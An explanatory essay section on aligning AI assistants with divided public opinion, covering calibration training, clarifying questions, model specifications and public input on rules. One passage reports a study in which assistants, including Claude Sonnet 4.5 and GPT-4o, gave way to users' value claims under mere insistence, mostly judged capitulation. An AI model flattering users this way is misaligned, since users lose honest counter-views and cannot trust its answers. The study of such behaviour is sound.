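| Version of the model | Average distance from the respondents |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.22 |
| One temperature for all questions | 0.17 |
| Trained, on questions it had not seen | 0.13 |
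| The best temperature for each question | 0.11 |

The last version is impractical because choosing its temperatures requires the survey results for every question. Using a single temperature achieved over half of the improvement that training did, so much of the original mismatch was overconfidence. The rest of the gain from training suggests that the model learned something about how opinion divides. Training on one topic also brought the model closer to the public on nearly every other topic, with some of the largest gains when it trained on politics and answered questions about trust in institutions.

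The model learned to spread its probability over the letters A to D in the right proportions, but this skill didn't extend to ordinary conversation. Jo asked the original and trained models for their thoughts on the death penalty and universal healthcare, among other questions, sampled 100 replies to each, and saw no difference between the two models. The trained model's accuracy on a general-knowledge test also fell on most topics.

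In a second experiment, Jo trained a model on short written answers from the game show *Family Feud*, for which 100 people respond to prompts such as naming something people read besides books. On new questions, the distance between the model's answers and the human answers fell by only 0.07, to 0.67 on a scale where 1 means no overlap. After this training, the model cut off about a third of its short stories and stopped its jokes before the punchline, probably because the training data had taught it to stop after a few words. This was one small model, and larger ones may behave differently, but developers who want an assistant to match opinion would need to check what else the training changes.

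### Asking before answering

About a fifth of the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues classified involved an unclear prompt. A model can remove these disagreements by asking the user what they meant, since someone who types "Pretend you are a postgresql server" knows which reading they intended.

An assistant can also ask a question that divides a contested request into cases, some of which are easier to judge. Suppose that half the parents who ask about a sixteen-year-old's phone have found signs that an adult stranger is contacting the child, and half are only curious. If 95% of people would help the first group and 45% would help the second, average support is 70%. Once the assistant asks for the parent's reason, the first half of the cases are nearly settled. Opinion on the other half is more evenly split than it was on the request as a whole, because the easy cases are gone and the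 conflict between responsibility and privacy remains. The assistant also can't check whether the parent's reply is true.

Ordinary preference data tend to discourage clarifying questions, because an annotator who compares one with a complete answer sees only that the question leaves the work undone. AI judges have a similar bias. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024), Michael Zhang, Knox and Choi proposed having simulated users with different intentions respond to the model's question, then labelling the question by how well the final answers suit each of them. On factual questions with several possible interpretations, this improved a combined measure of the answers' completeness and accuracy by 5% compared with labelling the first reply alone. They also used the method to train models to answer directly when a question was unnecessary.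 These experiments concern what a user meant, but a user can also make a clear request for something that other people think is wrong.

### Adapting to the user, or flattering them

A model that adapts to each user can look pluralistic without showing anyone a different opinion. Suppose 70% of users think parents should monitor teenagers' phones and 30% don't, and an assistant agrees with whoever is speaking. Its replies would split 70 to 30, just as its users do, but no user would hear the opposing view.

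In *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (May 2026), Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka argue that, within a conversation, a model should mark a view as one among several, point out when the user's view conflicts with other reasonable ones, and change its position only for a reason. Preference training works against the last of these, because a user who is annoyed by a reply is most likely to prefer that the next one give in.

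One study tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 198 conversations about subjects such as health, money and relationships. In each, the user made a claim involving values, then insisted on it or expressed displeasure without offering new evidence. The model moved towards the user's position in 73% of conversations. Independent annotators judged that 18% of these shifts had a proper basis, 49% were capitulation and the rest were mixed. GPT-4o, an older model, moved towards the user's position in 81% of the 100 conversations it was tested on, all drawn from the same set.

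Some of these shifts may have been reasonable, since the user's claim was broadly correct in a third of the conversations by design. But even if Claude moved towards the user in all of those, it must also have done so in about 60% of the others. It is less certain how many of the shifts were made for good or bad reasons. The annotators counted a change as capitulation whenever the reason for it was unclear, which would overstate capitulation, yet Vishwarupe and colleagues describe their figure as a lower bound. Their overall score is also hard to interpret. By definition, a conversation scores above zero only if the model's second reply marks its view as partial. Claude's replies did so 12% of the time, but the reported average score is 0.21, which is impossible if the average includes every conversation.

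The models held out best when someone could check the claims in dispute. They gave way most on personal and professional matters, where the disagreement was about values, as it is in the phone request. If the parent replied "I'm the parent, just tell me", the assistant could give the instructions and still say that many people would consider following them a breach of the child's trust. That would acknowledge the disagreement without settling whether giving the instructions was right.

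### Settling the question in writing

Developers can also decide contested cases in advance, in a model specification describing how their models should behave. Annotators or AI judges can then label answers by whether they follow the specification, not by personal preference. A rule about parents and minors, like the guidelines for Skywork-Reward-V2, could turn the seven-to-three split into ten labels for the same answer. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, note that developers around the world now publish such documents but have little independent guidance on how to write them.

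OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand people's values to use good judgment where their instructions run out. By default, the model should approach questions objectively. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not assume they want one based on what it thinks they want to hear. For example, a parent who asked for the strongest case for monitoring would get it, but one who only sounded worried should get an even-handed account.

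It is less clear what the Spec implies for the request itself. Faithfulness favours the parent's instruction, while care includes attention to everyone affected, including the child. Mowshowitz (2026), a writer on AI, compares the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and finds that the top-level rules, which users can't override, put more emphasis on the exposure of private personal information. The ten annotators' disagreement is close to the question of whether a parent who reads a sixteen-year-old's messages exposes private information in the relevant sense. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model or a reader what to do in hard cases.

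Under the same document, the model should cover several readings of an ambiguous request if it can and ask for clarification where needed. It may raise consequences the user has overlooked. It should not treat its guess about what the user would decide on reflection as the user's actual decision. The assistant could warn the parent about losing the child's trust, but it couldn't refuse on the ground that the parent would regret asking.

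Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models relies more on character and virtue than on rules of action. Under the version Anthropic published in January 2026, Claude should by default offer balanced information on contested questions and not volunteer opinions on hot-button political issues. This reticence applies where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should generally state it plainly.

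This distinction addresses a common objection to balance, that it misleads when one view is wrong. Sorensen and colleagues warn that a badly drawn window of reasonable answers produces false balance, and suggest that a model state how much support each answer has. The phone request raises both kinds of question. There is usually a factual answer to whether local law allows a parent to read a child's messages, so giving equal space to "yes" and "no" would be a mistake even if annotators split evenly. There is no such answer to whether the parent ought to read them. A label share of 0.7 doesn't show which kind of question annotators were answering, so the developer has to separate the facts from the values before training the model to be balanced.

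### Asking the public about the rules

To involve more people in writing its rules, the Model Spec, OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to judge answers to prompts on which the right behaviour was a matter of opinion (*Collective alignment*, 2025). Each person ranked four answers to each of between five and 20 prompts and explained their choices. A reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time on average. The disagreements were mostly over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

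An 80% agreement rate doesn't mean the rules suit everyone. If people split eight to two on every comparison and the Spec always took the larger side, agreement would be 80%, but the same kinds of people could be in the minority every time. Some of the agreement may also come from the ranking model's earlier training on human preferences rather than from the Spec's text. OpenAI points out that one sentence in the Spec, about fulfilling requests from any point on the opinion spectrum, can be interpreted in many ways.

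The company then looked for changes to the rules that participants' rankings and reasons supported. It adopted some and postponed or rejected others, in part because of risks that individual judgments don't reveal, such as mass political persuasion. The exercise dealt only with preferences shared across the crowd. OpenAI acknowledges that no single default will satisfy everyone on some questions where participants disagreed, and leaves those conflicts to later research. The exercise therefore helped correct rules that most participants disliked, but offered no procedure for splits like the one over the phone.

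### Where written rules run out

Researchers can look for gaps in a specification by finding requests on which models behave differently. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Jifan Zhang, Sleight and colleagues generated a large set of requests that force a choice between two legitimate values. They gave these to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI and scored how strongly each reply favoured each value. The models diverged significantly in more than 70,000 cases, and strong divergence often pointed to a problem in the specification, such as contradictory principles or a principle open to several readings.

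In this test, disagreement is a reason to examine the rule, whereas reweighting uses it to adjust how much an example counts in training. But models that learned from similar data might all explain how to read the child's messages, and the test would then miss that people are divided over the request.

Models also don't always follow rules that are clear. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models from six developers. The best average scores were 84% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on Anthropic's constitution and 79% for GPT-4.1. OpenAI's models did relatively well at presenting varied political opinions, but GPT-4.1 scored lower on avoiding political manipulation. All these models are now old, but Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI concedes its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec.

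Even if every model followed the same clear rule, somebody would have to choose that rule. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it doesn't want models to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society, because that would leave the company "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Its models instead follow a chain of command that runs from OpenAI to developers to users. On many questions this leaves the choice to the people it affects. But in the phone example, only the parent is in that chain, so a rule that defers to the user favours the parent over the child.
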